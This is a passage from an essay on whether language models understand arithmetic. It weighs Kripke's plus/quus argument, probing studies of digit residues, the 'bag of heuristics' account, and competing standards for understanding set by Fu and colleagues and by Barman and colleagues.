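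A model's training data is finite, so it is consistent with addition and with infinitely many other functions. Similarly, a probe that correctly predicts n mod 10 for every number from 0 to 999 could be reading a representation that does not encode the last digit of numbers from 1,000 onward.

The plus/quus argument applies to people as much as to models, since nobody has done more than a finite number of sums. It therefore can't show that people know addition and language models don't. It also implies nothing about accuracy. Barman and colleagues write that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse on longer numbers, but the same doubt would apply to a model that added perfectly at every length anyone tried. The collapse is better explained by something specific to the model, such as digit positions absent from its training data.

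Researchers can measure how far a model's behaviour agrees with addition without answering Kripke's sceptic about what the model means by "+". A trained model's parameters determine its response to any sum it can read, so researchers can give it a sum and compare its answer with the correct one.

### A bag of heuristics

One empirical account is that residues are real and useful but don't amount to a general method. According to Barman and colleagues' summary, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) found that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons instead of a general algorithm.

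Suppose a model computes 347 + 285 with a bag of heuristics, in which some neurons favour answers near 630 and others favour answers that end in 2. Together they pick out 632, although no neuron has added the two numbers. If the size estimate is 640 instead, the closest number ending in 2 is 642, and the answer is wrong by exactly ten. A bag of heuristics could therefore produce the errors that Levy and Geva observed.

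In this example, a probe can decode the last digit and the model uses it, so editing it would change the answer in the predicted way. Successful probes and interventions therefore don't count against the heuristics account, because the heuristics depend on residues as much as a tidier algorithm would.

Heuristics and algorithms aren't always easy to tell apart. You could call the 28 neurons that write the sum in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B a small bag of heuristics or a compact algorithm for finding the last two digits. The practical difference appears with longer numbers, since column addition repeats the same step for every further digit, whereas heuristics tied to particular ranges of numbers would need new neurons for each new range.

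### What would count as understanding

Fu and colleagues say a model has learned something functional when its vectors separate the residue classes, which number frequencies alone can't achieve. They cite faster learning of addition as evidence that this separation matters for performance. By this standard, transfer to number words, successful edits and the gains from training on geometry are all evidence of understanding, even if the model can only add fairly short numbers.

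Barman and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model that has learned a rule should be able to state it in general form, apply it to new values and repeat it as often as a problem requires. They accept that accuracy may fall gradually as problems get longer, because of limits on memory or precision, but they regard a sudden collapse as a sign that the model hasn't learned the rule. By their own argument, passing any finite number of such tests would not prove that the model had learned the rule.

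One test of the ability to state and apply a rule used 214 pairs of word problems. The model had to write a formula for one problem, such as (a − b − c) × d, and use it to solve another with a different story and different numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly about equally often, at 91.6 and 90.2 per cent, but scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formula.

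Correct answers aren't enough for Barman and colleagues either. They gave Qwen3-32B a procedure for adding one column at a time and asked it to record every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but recorded the correct steps for only 24 of them. Across sums of all lengths, the carry it recorded was right 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. The model evidently found most of its answers in some other way. Its reasoning mode was off, so the test didn't measure what language models can do at their best.

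An experiment on long numbers could meet both standards. Researchers would train a model on sums of up to 15 digits and test it on 18-digit sums, probing the residue in every column and swapping it for another. If the model got the sums right, the residues were still readable, and swapping them changed the matching digits, the result would show both the functional structure Fu and colleagues look for and the rule Barman and colleagues look for, which extends beyond its training examples.
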